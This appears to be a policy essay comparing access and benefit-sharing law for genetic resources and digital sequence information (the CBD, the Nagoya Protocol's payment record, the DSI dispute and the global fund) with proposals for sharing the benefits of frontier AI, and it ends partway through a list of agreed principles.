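# Digital sequence information and benefit-sharing treaties as a precedent for sharing frontier AI

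## What is benefit-sharing, and why compare genetic data with AI models?

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is an exchange in which a user gets access to a resource and gives the provider a share of the resulting benefits. States have negotiated over such exchanges for more than thirty years, first about plants, animals and microbes, and later about the genetic data that scientists read from them. Similar demands now arise over artificial intelligence. The simplest comparison is that genetic data and AI models are both valuable and nearly free to copy, but only a few states have the industry to make much money from them, and many of the others expect to lose out.

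### The bargain of 1992

The negotiations go back to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty. Its three objectives, set out in Article 1, are to conserve biological diversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share fairly the benefits of using genetic resources. The means listed in the article include access to the resources, technology transfer and funding.

Much of the world's biological diversity lies in poorer countries, while most of the companies that can turn it into drugs or seeds are in richer ones. Under the CBD, states have sovereign rights over the genetic resources in their territory and can set conditions on who takes them, and whoever uses the resources shares the benefits. In theory, income from a forest gives its government a reason to keep the forest standing. The magazine Research Features describes the aim as making the protection of biodiversity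 more attractive economically. Resentment of past plant collecting also played a part. In *Large Looting Models*, Jim Thomas recalls the gentleman collectors who carried off plants for rubber plantations two centuries ago, and calls the practice biopiracy, as campaigners do.

In 2010 the parties added the Nagoya Protocol, which set out a procedure for applying the principle. The user first obtains the provider's permission (prior informed consent) and then signs a contract on how to share the benefits (mutually agreed terms). In the protocol's preamble, reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA, the parties reaffirm "the sovereign rights of States over their natural resources".

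Article 2 of the Convention on Biological Diversity defines genetic material as "any material of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of ...", and genetic resources as genetic material of actual or potential value. The word "potential" makes the second definition very broad, because almost anything alive might turn out to be useful some day. Both definitions cover only "material", however, a limit that later caused a great deal of trouble.

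A provider is the state or community that supplies the resource. A country can provide organisms that grow wild there or seeds from a collection, even if the seeds originated elsewhere. A user is the company, researcher or state that uses the resource. The protocol's definitions, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms*, limit "use" to research and development on the resource's genetic or biochemical composition. Studying the coffee plant's genes to breed a hardier variety therefore counts as use, but importing coffee beans to roast them does not.

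The benefits can be monetary, such as an access fee or a royalty on sales, or non-monetary, such as training, data, technology, joint research, or access to the product. For a country with few laboratories, taking part in the research may be worth more than a royalty on a drug that might never reach the market.

### From sample to sequence

Negotiators wrote these rules for things that somebody has to pick, catch or dig up. Digital sequence information (DSI) is the treaty term for genetic sequence data and possibly related data derived from genetic resources, though the parties have never agreed on a precise definition. The core of DSI is a string of letters that stand for the chemical units of a DNA molecule.

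In a hypothetical case, a researcher collects a bacterium from a hot spring, reads the gene for an enzyme that works at high temperatures, and uploads the sequence to a public database. Years later, a detergent company on another continent downloads the sequence, orders a synthetic copy of the gene, inserts it into an industrial microbe, and sells the enzyme. The bacterium never leaves its country, and the company never asks that country for permission because it doesn't need a sample.

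The infrastructure in this example already exists on a large scale. Frison and Tsioumani's *Access and Benefit Sharing and Digital Sequence Information* describes the main framework for storing and sharing such data, a collaboration between public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. It dates from the late 1970s and connects more than 700 public databases. Much of what a company might want to know about a gene is therefore already online and free to copy. In 2024 the parties to the CBD responded with the Cali Fund, a common fund that large companies using DSI should pay into.

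### What a frontier model is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In practice, such a model is a very large file of numbers. Engineers start with arbitrary numbers, run huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of calculations, and have a program adjust the numbers whenever the output is wrong. The final numbers are the trained weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

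A model's owner can release the weights or keep them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once copies are circulating, the owner has no practical way to recall them. With hosted access, the weights stay on the owner's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the owner can monitor, charge for or end the use. Open weights resemble a genetic sequence in a public database, but a hosted model has no real counterpart there, because people can rely on it for years without ever holding a copy.

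Producing model weights costs far more than copying them. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times the computing power it used for GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of advanced chips, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The chips are also a bottleneck because, for many steps in the supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Belfield concedes that the argument is weaker if progress does not keep depending on ever more computing power.

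In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) count mainly the United States and China as "frontier AI states", with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier. Leading states are those whose companies build frontier AI, and lagging states are those that depend on others for it. AI benefit-sharing covers deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI, the means of building it, or the income it produces.

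How badly the lagging states need such efforts is open to dispute. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's present course could shut billions of people out of its benefits. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) partly corrects this view, noting that markets alone have already spread some consumer AI products around the world at high rates. It argues that the infrastructure and institutions people need to gain much from these products remain uneven.

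### Who has made the comparison

The literature that joins the two subjects is thin. Most of it consists of a footnote here and a paragraph there.

The footnote comes from a paper by Belfield, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, that sets out four institutions for governing frontier AI. Its main models come from nuclear energy, such as an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty for chips. Belfield turns to biodiversity only in this note, which discusses countries outside a proposed American-led project. Belfield writes that there is a moral case for sharing with them, and a fairness case because everyone bears some of the risk, but that many international agreements look more like "deals". Under the CBD and its protocols, poorer countries offered genetic resources and cooperation on biosafety, and received a promise of shared benefits. Belfield suggests that the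 "data commons" on which companies train their models may be analogous to genetic resources, and that AI misuse in a poorer country could threaten rich ones just as a biosafety failure there could. Belfield leaves the question of how much bargaining power this gives anyone to further research.

Several other works address the data side of the comparison. Modern Diplomacy's *Data Ownership in the Era of Data Colonialism* (2026) proposes applying Nagoya's principle whenever a company or country trains commercial AI on another country's datasets. Thomas points out that the Cali decision includes AI companies among the users of DSI who should pay, and thinks it could be a good precedent for other training data, including creative works. Thomas's reservation is that a general fund also cuts the link between a community and the company that uses its resources. Schulz and Loewen-Colón (2026), in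 *Preventing AI Extractivism*, argue for combining ABS with Indigenous data justice in the governance of AI data. Arita, writing from the genetic side in *Data sovereignty and open sharing*, connects benefit-sharing for DSI with the growing importance of data sovereignty in the age of AI. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) makes a related comparison between recordings of brain activity and the tissue samples and biobanks long debated in bioethics, where the parties are patients and companies more often than states.

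Fewer writers have asked what the record of benefit-sharing for genetic resources implies for access to AI models. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) comes closest, but gives the question only a few sentences. It says that, despite several agreements, countries that share their genetic resources usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in exchange. Modern Diplomacy, by contrast, credits the Nagoya Protocol with ensuring that countries are compensated. These claims contradict each other, and neither piece examines the evidence.

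The Institute for Law & AI's 2023 literature review, *International AI Institutions*, confirms how little AI scholars had used the biodiversity treaties. It lists Nagoya's clearing-house, an information exchange for ABS, among promising examples that nobody had yet invoked for AI. Two of the proposals it describes for spreading AI's benefits draw on nuclear precedents instead. In one, Stafford and Trager argue that when one state is far ahead, both leader and laggards gain from a bargain in which the laggards get the technology and the leader no longer has to worry that they will race to catch up. The circle of authors is also small. Wiaterek and Snoeij both worked on the framework by Adan and colleagues, as did José Jaime Villalobos, a co-author of the 2023 review.

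The training-data and model comparisons are worth keeping separate because they put poorer countries in opposite roles. If training data are the resource, these countries are providers, much as they are under the CBD, and can ask for something in return. If the model is the resource, the leading states are the providers, and a lagging state that wants access is in the position of a drug company seeking genetic resources, but without the company's money. It has to offer something else. Belfield suggests data and cooperation on safety, and published comparisons have gone little further.

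### Three senses of "precedent"

People who call the genetic treaties a precedent for AI may mean that a legal rule already applies, that a pattern of negotiation is likely to repeat, or that there is a design to copy.

The legal claim that benefit-sharing treaties cover AI models fails because a genetic resource has to contain functional units of heredity, and a file of weights contains none. Whether a company owes something for training a model on genetic sequences is a separate question, about the sequences. Treaties also bind only their parties, and *Indigenous peoples' contributions to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Parks and Tsioumani) notes that the one notable absentee from the CBD is the United States, which is also one of the two main frontier AI states. The best hope for a legal rule would be a general duty to share benefits that applies beyond the treaty it came from.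 *Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing in a New Treaty* (Morgera 2018) argues that benefit-sharing has increasingly become a self-standing obligation in biodiversity law that can fit into different regimes. But Morgera means regimes for natural resources, and a trained model is an industrial product.

The claim about a negotiating pattern is more plausible. The CBD's central bargain tied conservation, which richer states wanted, to a share of the proceeds for the states whose cooperation they needed. For AI, the corresponding goal would be safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, predicts that many countries away from the frontier will make their participation in any international AI regime depend on how it distributes the benefits. The forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether the leading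 states will need those countries enough to share the benefits with them.

A design is a treaty structure or mechanism that negotiators could reuse for a different subject. One example is the overall form of the CBD, a broad treaty to which states later add protocols with more specific duties. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention of this kind on AI. Other designs concern money. Bilateral benefit-sharing uses a separate contract for each access, as under Nagoya, while multilateral benefit-sharing uses common rules and usually a common fund. A fund can also take decoupled payments, which do not depend on tracing which resource went into which product. This is appealing for AI because it is very hard to trace one document's contribution to one answer. Some designs are still being developed. In June 2026 the CBD's secretariat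 circulated *Study on tools and models, such as databases* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), which covers ways of making sequence data public transparently and accountably.

Either the pattern or the design can also be relevant to AI without the other. Lagging states might demand a fund for AI because they won one for genetic sequences, even if that fund has collected almost nothing. And a payment rule that worked well for seeds or viruses would not help them if the leading states saw no reason to negotiate.

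## What has the Nagoya Protocol delivered?

The Nagoya Protocol, with its system of bilateral contracts, came into force in 2014. In 2026 its parties published their first national reports on how the system was working. Together they had received about $54 million, of which India received about $35 million.

### One access, from application to payment

Suppose the detergent company from the earlier example does need a living sample of the hot-spring bacterium. It starts with the provider country's national focal point, an office that tells applicants how to apply. Article 13 of the treaty, published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Nagoya Protocol* (2025), requires every party to have a focal point and a competent national authority, which grants or refuses access. Article 6 requires the authority to decide in writing within a reasonable time. The company needs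 the state's prior informed consent unless the state waives that requirement. If an indigenous or local community has an established right to grant access to the bacterium, the state must also take measures aimed at obtaining that community's consent.

The company then negotiates mutually agreed terms. Article 6 requires these to be in writing and suggests clauses on benefit-sharing, intellectual property, disputes, use by third parties and changes of purpose, such as when a research project becomes a product. Article 5 requires fair and equitable sharing, but the Protocol sets no royalty rate, so the payment depends on national law and bargaining. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) gives the terms of one Ethiopian agreement: $50,000 up front, a $2,000 annual licence fee and 3.5% of net profits.

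Once the two sides have agreed, the authority issues a permit and notifies the ABS Clearing-House, the Protocol's online information exchange. Under Article 17, the published permit becomes an internationally recognized certificate of compliance. Unless the details are confidential, the certificate lists the provider, the user, the resource and whether the use is commercial. In other countries, it is evidence that the company has both consent and a contract.

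Once a sample leaves the country, the provider loses most practical control over it, because its inspectors have no power to enter foreign laboratories. Article 15 therefore obliges the user's country to take measures so that anyone using foreign genetic resources on its territory has followed the provider's rules on consent and contracts. Article 17 adds checkpoints, which are offices that collect information from users at some point between research and sale. In the European Union, researchers file a declaration of due diligence, and users file another at the final stage of product development. Elsewhere the checkpoint may be a patent office, a border post or a research funder. Checkpoints should pass this information to the provider, normally through a notice in the Clearing-House.

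Article 15 covers whether a company obtained consent and agreed terms, but not whether it later paid what it owed. A provider that doesn't get its royalty has to enforce the contract through court or arbitration, and Article 18 requires parties to the Protocol to make legal recourse available for such disputes.

This arrangement needs laws in both the provider's country and the user's country. A provider with excellent laws can do little once a sample reaches a country that doesn't check for compliance. The user's country enforces the provider's rules, so it can't act if the provider has no rules or can't explain them. German officials, for example, asked some provider countries whether their ABS laws applied to a particular case. The focal points didn't reply, and Germany had to drop the proceedings even though someone may have broken the law. Côte d'Ivoire received requests from users,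 mainly collections that held its genetic resources, who wanted to put their paperwork in order. It couldn't process the requests because it had no ABS legislation.

### What governments reported

According to the CBD Secretariat's *Second assessment and review*, the parties had until 28 February 2026 to submit their reports, and 96 of the 142 had done so by 9 March. The Secretariat combined these reports with other official records and compared the results with a 2018 baseline. Far more of the system exists now than in 2018.

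| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Protocol | 105 | 142 |
| Parties with at least some ABS measures | 75 | 110 |
| Parties with a competent national authority | 57 | 105 |
| Parties that have issued permits | 19 | 64 |
| Certificates of compliance in the Clearing-House | 146 | 6,269 |
| Parties with a checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Checkpoint notices in the Clearing-House | 0 | 371 |

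Governments assessed themselves, however, and applied different standards. Of the 110 parties with ABS measures, only 66 thought they had all the measures they needed. Some of the permits, such as export permits, may have nothing to do with an ABS law.

Two organisations have added up the monetary benefits. In July 2026 Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, published an analysis of 103 national reports. They found ABS legislation in 65 of the countries, and only 22 of those reported any monetary benefits. The rest entered zero or left the space blank. The reported benefits totalled about $54 million, including about $4 million for traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources. Covington advises life-sciences companies on ABS, and Van Vooren is the industry representative on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, so the firm has an interest in what replaces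 bilateral contracts.

The CBD Secretariat prepared its own figures for a meeting of the convention's implementation body in Nairobi in August 2026, and they are close to Covington's. It found that 28 parties had reported receiving money, and that the 23 that gave amounts had received about $53 million in total. India's share was $34.6 million, against $35.1 million in Covington's count. The Secretariat also drew on reports under the CBD itself, which helps to explain why it found more recipients. Some entries were ambiguous, so it averaged the lowest and highest readings. The close match suggests that both added up the amounts correctly, but both relied on what governments chose to report.

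India accounts for about 65% of both totals. In Covington's count, India, Costa Rica, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil together received about 92% of the total. Brazil received its $2 million over about 25 years, longer than the Protocol has existed, so the Protocol can't account for all of it.

Over the average reporting period of about 8.5 years, $54 million comes to about $6.4 million a year (the article gives $6.2 million), or roughly $290,000 a year for each of the 22 recipients. The average for the 21 recipients other than India is about $106,000 a year, which might pay for a few officials. In 2022 governments set a target of mobilising $200 billion a year for biodiversity from all sources, a figure that came up again in Nairobi, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). Nagoya payments amount to about 0.003% of that target.

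### Why so little money?

Van Vooren and Gevrenova blame the Protocol's design. A multinational needs tracking systems, written procedures and specialist staff to comply with more than 100 national ABS laws. They say this costs a large company between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and a few companies more than $10 million. A company at the top of that range spends more on compliance in a year than all 22 countries together receive in benefits.

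Covington drew these cost figures from its own legal practice. It names no companies and provides no sample that others could check, and it sells the kind of advice it is pricing. But the comparison would still hold if the figures were greatly exaggerated, because about twenty companies spending $300,000 each would match the yearly payments.

Providers have costs too. The administrator of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on running it between 2020 and May 2025. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put this at 16% of Brazil's reported income, but they compare about five years of costs with 25 years of income, so the real share may be higher. Several governments told the Secretariat that they lacked people who understood biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation. Users thought the rate Peru set for traditional knowledge, 15% of net sales, was too high, and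 Peru suspects that this has made agreements harder to reach.

India's experience suggests that a country with a working system and plenty of users can raise some money through bilateral contracts, but India averages only a little over $4 million a year. Payments there have reached more than 210 individual claimants and 10,414 local biodiversity management committees.

Companies may also be using genetic resources without paying, and user countries may be failing to catch them. There is some evidence of weak enforcement. Only 33 parties have checkpoints that received any information from users, and the 371 published notices are few compared with roughly 24,000 permits. Nineteen parties had found and dealt with breaches of their rules. Germany imposed fines in two cases, and the United Kingdom sent 12 letters of advice. These low figures could mean that most users comply or that countries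 rarely check. Van Vooren and Gevrenova say they do not see avoidance in practice, but companies that hire a law firm to advise them on ABS are probably more careful than most.

The shortage of checkpoints is less serious than the overall count suggests, because the Secretariat found them in 94% of the Protocol's parties in the United Nations' Western European and others group, which includes many of the main user countries. Most of the parties without checkpoints are in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Gaps in membership may be a bigger problem, since 54 of the CBD's parties have not joined the Protocol, including 11 of the 29 in the Western European and others group. The United States is not a party to either treaty.

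A simpler explanation is that few contracts have led to a product. Most permits that governments reported were for non-commercial work, though at least 17 parties had also issued commercial ones. Access fees and other upfront payments were the most common form of income, reported by 22 parties, while 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. Even a successful product can take decades to develop. Costa Rica began making commercial agreements in the 1990s, mostly with drug companies, but they brought in little. In the past decade it has worked more with makers of cosmetics, plant-based medicines and supplements, whose products reach the market sooner. The CBD Secretariat expects benefits to become more widespread as parties gain experience. That may be right, but a total accumulated over many years can't show whether income is rising.

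The cash total is also incomplete. South Africa did not count payments directly to the people who harvest the plants, South Korea keeps its figures secret to protect companies, and many other parties have no system for tracking what they receive.

The Secretariat counted 59 parties that had received non-monetary benefits, about twice as many as had received money. The usual forms were research results, joint publications and training. Costa Rica has received 99 final research projects and 33 scientific publications since 2020, and Malawi has had laboratory training in genomic analysis and funding for several doctoral students. Nobody has put a dollar value on these benefits, and they are hard to compare. Sending a finished paper costs the user almost nothing, and many researchers would have done it anyway, but a funded doctorate might be worth more to a small country than a typical access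 fee.

The scarcity of commercial use is the explanation with the most direct support, because research permits rarely produce royalties. Commercial use may be scarce because transaction costs are high, or because companies can work from sequences in public databases, which many states think the Protocol doesn't cover. Stricter checkpoints would do little to address either cause.

### The case for keeping the contracts

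Van Vooren and Gevrenova criticise the Protocol, but they write that it "was never only about finance" and that it reflects a cultural shift towards treating genetic resources as part of a nation's natural heritage. Frison and Tsioumani assess ABS in general in their chapter of Lawson, Rourke and Humphries's *Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources, Information and Traditional Knowledge* (2023). They find that ABS has failed to produce the money people expected for conservation and has done little to narrow the gap in research capacity between rich and poor countries. But they credit it with creating binding obligations and bringing an ethos of sharing into international environmental law.

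On this view, ABS gives a country the right to decide who uses its resources and on what terms, and that right can matter even when it brings in no money. Malaysia's rules allow it to refuse a permit on grounds including food security, ethical values and environmental impact. Kiribati bars researchers who break its rules from working there again.

However, states already had sovereign rights over their genetic resources under the 1992 convention. The Protocol mainly added a duty, in its Article 15, for other countries to help enforce the provider country's rules, so this defence depends on how well that duty works in practice. It sometimes does work. After one checkpoint notice, the provider country told Germany that a user's documents were not valid ABS documents. Germany made the user apply for the right ones, and the provider country issued them.

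Bilateral contracts can also direct benefits to particular people. Bhutan received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge, of which $29,096 went directly to the community groups that had provided the knowledge and resources. In Ethiopia, a project based on East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that pumps water to one village around the clock. A global fund could finance similar projects, but it would not by itself give communities any say over who uses their plants.

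The evidence that the Protocol has helped conservation is weaker. Of the 73 parties that reported it had, 39 answered only "yes, to some extent". Some countries counted drafting an ABS law as a benefit, because it raised awareness and trained the people involved.

Single-country contracts also work poorly for species found in more than one country. If a plant grows in four countries, a company can go to whichever offers the easiest terms, and Article 11 obliges the four only to "endeavour to cooperate". The drafters foresaw part of this problem, and Article 10 requires the parties to consider a global multilateral mechanism for cross-border resources and for cases where nobody can obtain consent. The parties have been discussing one in expert meetings, studies and online forums since shortly after 2010.

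The Nairobi meeting adopted a recommendation on the review of the Protocol, whose parties then met in Yerevan in October. The CBD Secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions no result from the review. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that during the Nairobi talks on a multilateral mechanism for sequence data, India and Bahrain had insisted that the mechanism preserve states' sovereign rights and the integrity of their national ABS laws. Companies want to know whether paying into the mechanism would exempt them from those laws.

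## Why did digital sequences escape the Nagoya rules?

The Nagoya Protocol's duties begin when somebody obtains a physical sample. A company that can download the sequence, like the detergent maker in the hot-spring example, doesn't need one.

Bagley (2022), in *"Just" Sharing*, gives the example of an Ebola drug. Germany's Bernhard Nocht Institute held a virus strain from a survivor of the 2014 outbreak in Guinea. Anyone who wanted a physical sample had to sign an agreement that a commercial product would require benefit-sharing negotiations with Guinea. But the institute also uploaded the strain's sequence to GenBank, the American public database, without conditions. The company Regeneron used that sequence to help develop Inmazeb, which American regulators approved in October 2020. There is no sign that Regeneron used the institute's samples, and it owed Guinea nothing. There were other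 gaps too, since the United States is outside both treaties and Guinea had no ABS law.

### How the databases work

GenBank is the American partner in the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, whose other two partners are in Europe and Japan. A researcher submits a sequence to one of the three. *DDBJ update in 2025* explains that the sequence then gets a permanent accession number and that all three partners distribute copies. Most life-science journals require that number before they publish results based on a sequence, so in practice scientists have to deposit their data.

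Users don't have to register or log in. The collaboration refuses to attach statements limiting use to a record, and *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration* (2020) confirms that the partners do not track who uses individual sequences. Although access is free, GenBank warns users that some submitters may claim patents or other rights over their data.

By August 2021 GenBank held more than 940 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and the number was doubling about every 18 months. GenBank belongs to the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration. According to *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information will support both science and biodiversity* (2022), more than 10 to 15 million people use the collaboration's data and download all or part of it 34 million times a year. Publications linked to the data cite 44 sequences on average.

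Information on where sequences come from is incomplete but improving. A 2020 study for the CBD's parties found a country of origin for 56% of the relevant non-human data. *DDBJ update in 2024* reports that in March 2023 the collaboration began requiring the place and time of collection for new samples, unless the submitter declares a valid exemption. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2024* found that the share of samples naming a country rose from 70% in the four months before the change to 92% in the four months after it.

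Other databases that reuse or add to the data often don't show this information. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (2026) describes a spot check of 18 databases that hold non-human data collected from the wild. Only five had a visible field for the place of collection. The check was small and dates from 2023, but it suggests that better labels when data is deposited won't automatically reach the people who use it.

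The origin figures also show that the United States is one of the four largest sources of the data, which doesn't fit the usual picture of poor providers and rich users. The United States asks for no benefit-sharing, so users of many sequences would owe no benefits even if every country's ABS law applied to sequence data.

In an analysis cited by John and Chandrashekar (2026) in *CBD COP17*, the Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy group, complains that institutions in developed countries largely control the major databases and let users download anonymously. According to *The INSDC specifications* (2026), the collaboration has committed to admitting new members. That might spread control more widely, but providers still wouldn't know who had downloaded which sequences.

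### Is a sequence a genetic resource?

The legal dispute is about how broadly to read two words in the treaties. "Material" limits what counts as a genetic resource, and "utilization" is the Nagoya Protocol's term for research and development on genetic resources. An example is the earlier case of the detergent company, if it only downloads the sequence.

Canada, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland have argued that genetic resources are physical things. On their view, a provider can write a clause about sequence data into the contract when it hands over a sample, but that clause binds only those who signed it, so the detergent company owes nothing. Canada and the EU add that free public data are already a non-monetary benefit for everyone. Bagley finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that sequences lie outside the treaties altogether, because then there would be no benefits to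 share.

Bhutan, Kenya and Malaysia are among the countries that treat the sequence itself as a genetic resource. The company would then need consent and a contract from the country where the bacterium lived. *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation of the Convention* (2023) defends this reading, arguing that "genetic resources" is a vague term whose meaning should evolve with the science. It cites a World Trade Organization ruling that "resources" can include non-living things such as minerals. But minerals are material, so the ruling doesn't remove the main difficulty.

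Bagley prefers to treat the sequence as a result of using a genetic resource, since somebody had to study the organism to read it. The Protocol requires consent only for access to the genetic resources themselves, so the company could download the sequence without it. But the Protocol also requires users to share the benefits of utilization, including those from later commercial products, so the company would owe something when it sold the enzyme. This reading fits the Protocol's text better because it doesn't stretch the word "material". However, the user and provider are supposed to agree on the terms of sharing, and the company has no contract with anyone, so it would have no obvious way to pay what it owed.

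A court might have resolved the question, but as of 2022 no state had ever used the CBD's procedure for settling disputes. The parties had to negotiate instead, and they couldn't even agree on what to call the subject. Völkerrechtsblog's *A multilateral mechanism for digital sequence information* notes that life scientists normally refer to nucleotide and amino acid sequences. Canada and the United States preferred "genetic sequence data". In 2018 an expert group concluded that "digital sequence information" was probably the wrong term, but kept it as a placeholder until the parties could agree on another.

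A second expert group tried to set the limits of the term in 2020, and its conclusions appear in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2021). At its narrowest, DSI could mean data on DNA and RNA. A wider definition would add proteins and the chemical marks that affect how genes work, and the widest would also include metabolites and other large molecules. The experts agreed to leave out traditional knowledge associated with the resource, for which the treaties already require benefit-sharing.

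The definition of "digital sequence information" would affect who had to pay. A drug company that works from a protein's structure might owe nothing under the narrowest definition but have to pay under a wider one. By using the term as a placeholder, governments could discuss payments without first deciding exactly what the payments would cover.

### The case on each side

Biodiverse developing countries could argue that technology had changed the deal after they signed it, because companies could now take the useful part of an organism without returning to the country it came from. Free data did not make up for this, because a laboratory without equipment, trained staff or reliable electricity can do little with it. South Africa told the CBD Secretariat that it could not give a concrete case, because a sequence obtained on academic terms could end up in commercial use without the provider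 knowing. Bagley adds that companies expect payment for patented inventions even when everybody benefits from them, and asks why providers of genetic resources should be treated differently.

A 2020 study that Bagley led for the CBD Secretariat found that at least 16 countries had domestic measures covering DSI and at least 18 more were preparing them. Some required consent and a contract to use the data alone, and others asked only for a share of the benefits. None of the countries with measures reported receiving any money from them. This is strong evidence that national laws can't collect payments by themselves, although Bagley thinks governments also used access restrictions to gain leverage in the negotiations.

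Industrialised states and companies had a good argument that requiring permits for sequences would slow research. Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers could start work without waiting for a permit. By contrast, European users of physical genetic resources reported that each negotiation cost between €500 and €10,000 and took up to 500 hours of staff time and as long as three years. At a public meeting in 2020, an American official called attempts to restrict access to DSI "a threat to R&D, food security and public health".

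Companies also argued that any single sequence is usually worth very little. Bagley replies that this should affect how much they pay, but doesn't show that they should pay nothing. Most of the industry's case is about the burden of asking permission, so it is much weaker against a payment made after a company has sold something.

Many scientists who defended open data drew the same distinction. *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information* supports sharing benefits through a multilateral system but rejects permission for each sequence as unworkable. It also warns that losing open access would hurt researchers in poorer countries who depend on the public databases. In *What does the 2022 UN Biodiversity Summit outcome on digital sequence information*, Switzer, Morgera and colleagues warn that researchers could avoid data from countries with demanding rules. They also note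 that openness can discourage sharing, because some scientists in poorer countries hesitate to publish sequences that better-equipped laboratories may exploit first.

Indigenous peoples had a claim to control as well as to money. If a company can recreate a plant's key genes from data, controlling who takes the plant no longer protects the community. Open-science advocates use the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objected that such principles leave out history and differences in power. In 2018 it published the CARE principles to complement them, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the hardest of these to combine with anonymous downloads. A common fund could pay communities but couldn't restore their power to refuse access.

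### Ways to pay, and why tracing fails

By December 2022 negotiators had many options. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2022), a working group's draft decision, included the following.

| Option | Who would pay | What someone would have to trace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply national ABS laws to each sequence | The user, under a contract with each country of origin | Every sequence, from origin to product | A separate negotiation for each country |
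| Use standard licence terms | The user, often when a product reaches the market | Which sequences went into the product | Less negotiation, but the same tracing |
| Charge for database access | Anyone who downloads, through a subscription or a small fee | Nothing after the download | Universities would pay as well as companies, and open access would end |
| Levy 1% on retail sales in developed countries | Sellers or buyers of products based on genetic resources | Which products count, but not which country's sequences they used | Governments would have to pass laws to collect it |
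| No payment for DSI | Nobody | Nothing | Providers would get no new income and could keep adding national rules |

Charges could also apply to laboratory equipment or to cloud storage for sequences. Both are easier to collect than a royalty, but public research would again have to pay along with business. The African Group, which negotiates for African states, proposed the 1% levy in June 2021. Under its proposal, communities and others would compete for grants from a global fund, and companies that already shared benefits under a bilateral contract would be exempt.

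Many negotiators gave up on tracing because a single product can draw on so many sequences. Suppose the detergent company wants a better enzyme than the one from the hot spring. It downloads 2,000 related sequences, compares them, and designs a new enzyme from the features that the heat-tolerant ones share. The International Chamber of Commerce has described real projects like this, in which the product's sequence is a kind of average of hundreds or thousands of others.

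If origin labels were as common as in the 2020 study, 1,120 of the 2,000 sequences would name a country. Suppose these came from 56 countries, 20 from each, and the company agreed to pay 1% of the enzyme's €10 million annual revenue, or €100,000 a year. Divided equally, that would be €50 per sequence and €1,000 per country. Negotiating a contract with one country could cost the company from half of that country's annual payment to ten times as much, based on the rates European users reported. The other €44,000 would be owed for the 880 unlabelled sequences, with no country to receive it.

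An equal division would also be arbitrary, because one sequence might have supplied a crucial feature while another only helped the designers rule something out. Related organisms in different countries often share identical stretches of DNA, so even a correctly labelled sequence may have other possible sources. Nobody could work out from the finished enzyme which sequences the company had consulted, so a provider would have to rely on the company's own records.

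Some researchers proposed recording each transfer of a sequence on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The 2020 study of databases and traceability explained why this works better for bitcoin. Owners have a reason to keep a bitcoin on its ledger because it is worthless elsewhere, whereas a sequence sent by email is just as useful as before.

Tracing can still work in simple cases, such as the Ebola drug, where the company used an identifiable strain from a known country. A hybrid proposal in the draft would have kept direct negotiation for products whose sequences came from a single known country, and used a multilateral system when the sequences came from several countries or no country could be identified. But this would give companies a reason to hide or change the origin. A researcher can use a standard search tool to look for a similar sequence from a country that requires no benefit-sharing.

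### From Cancún to Decision 15/9

The Convention on Biological Diversity's official timeline of the negotiations starts with the parties' 2016 conference in Cancún, where they ordered a study and set up the first expert group. At their next conference, in Egypt in November 2018, they acknowledged their disagreement about benefit-sharing and promised to work towards a solution. They commissioned four more studies, on the meaning of DSI, the databases, traceability and national laws.

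The pandemic then delayed the 2020 conference until December 2022, when it met in Montreal. Officials used the time to compare the options in online seminars and informal talks. This probably helped, because the practical problems with tracing were well documented by the time ministers met. The working group's draft of 5 December still left open the choice between more analysis, a pilot scheme and an actual benefit-sharing system.

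Two weeks later the parties chose the last of these. In Decision 15/9, which has the same title as the draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's records, they established a multilateral mechanism with a global fund. They also agreed that any solution should:

- be efficient, feasible and practical;
- produce more benefits than costs, counting both money and other benefits;
- be effective;
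- give providers and users legal clarity and certainty;
- avoid hindering research and innovation;
- be consistent with open access to data;
- avoid conflict with international legal obligations;
- work alongside other ABS agreements;
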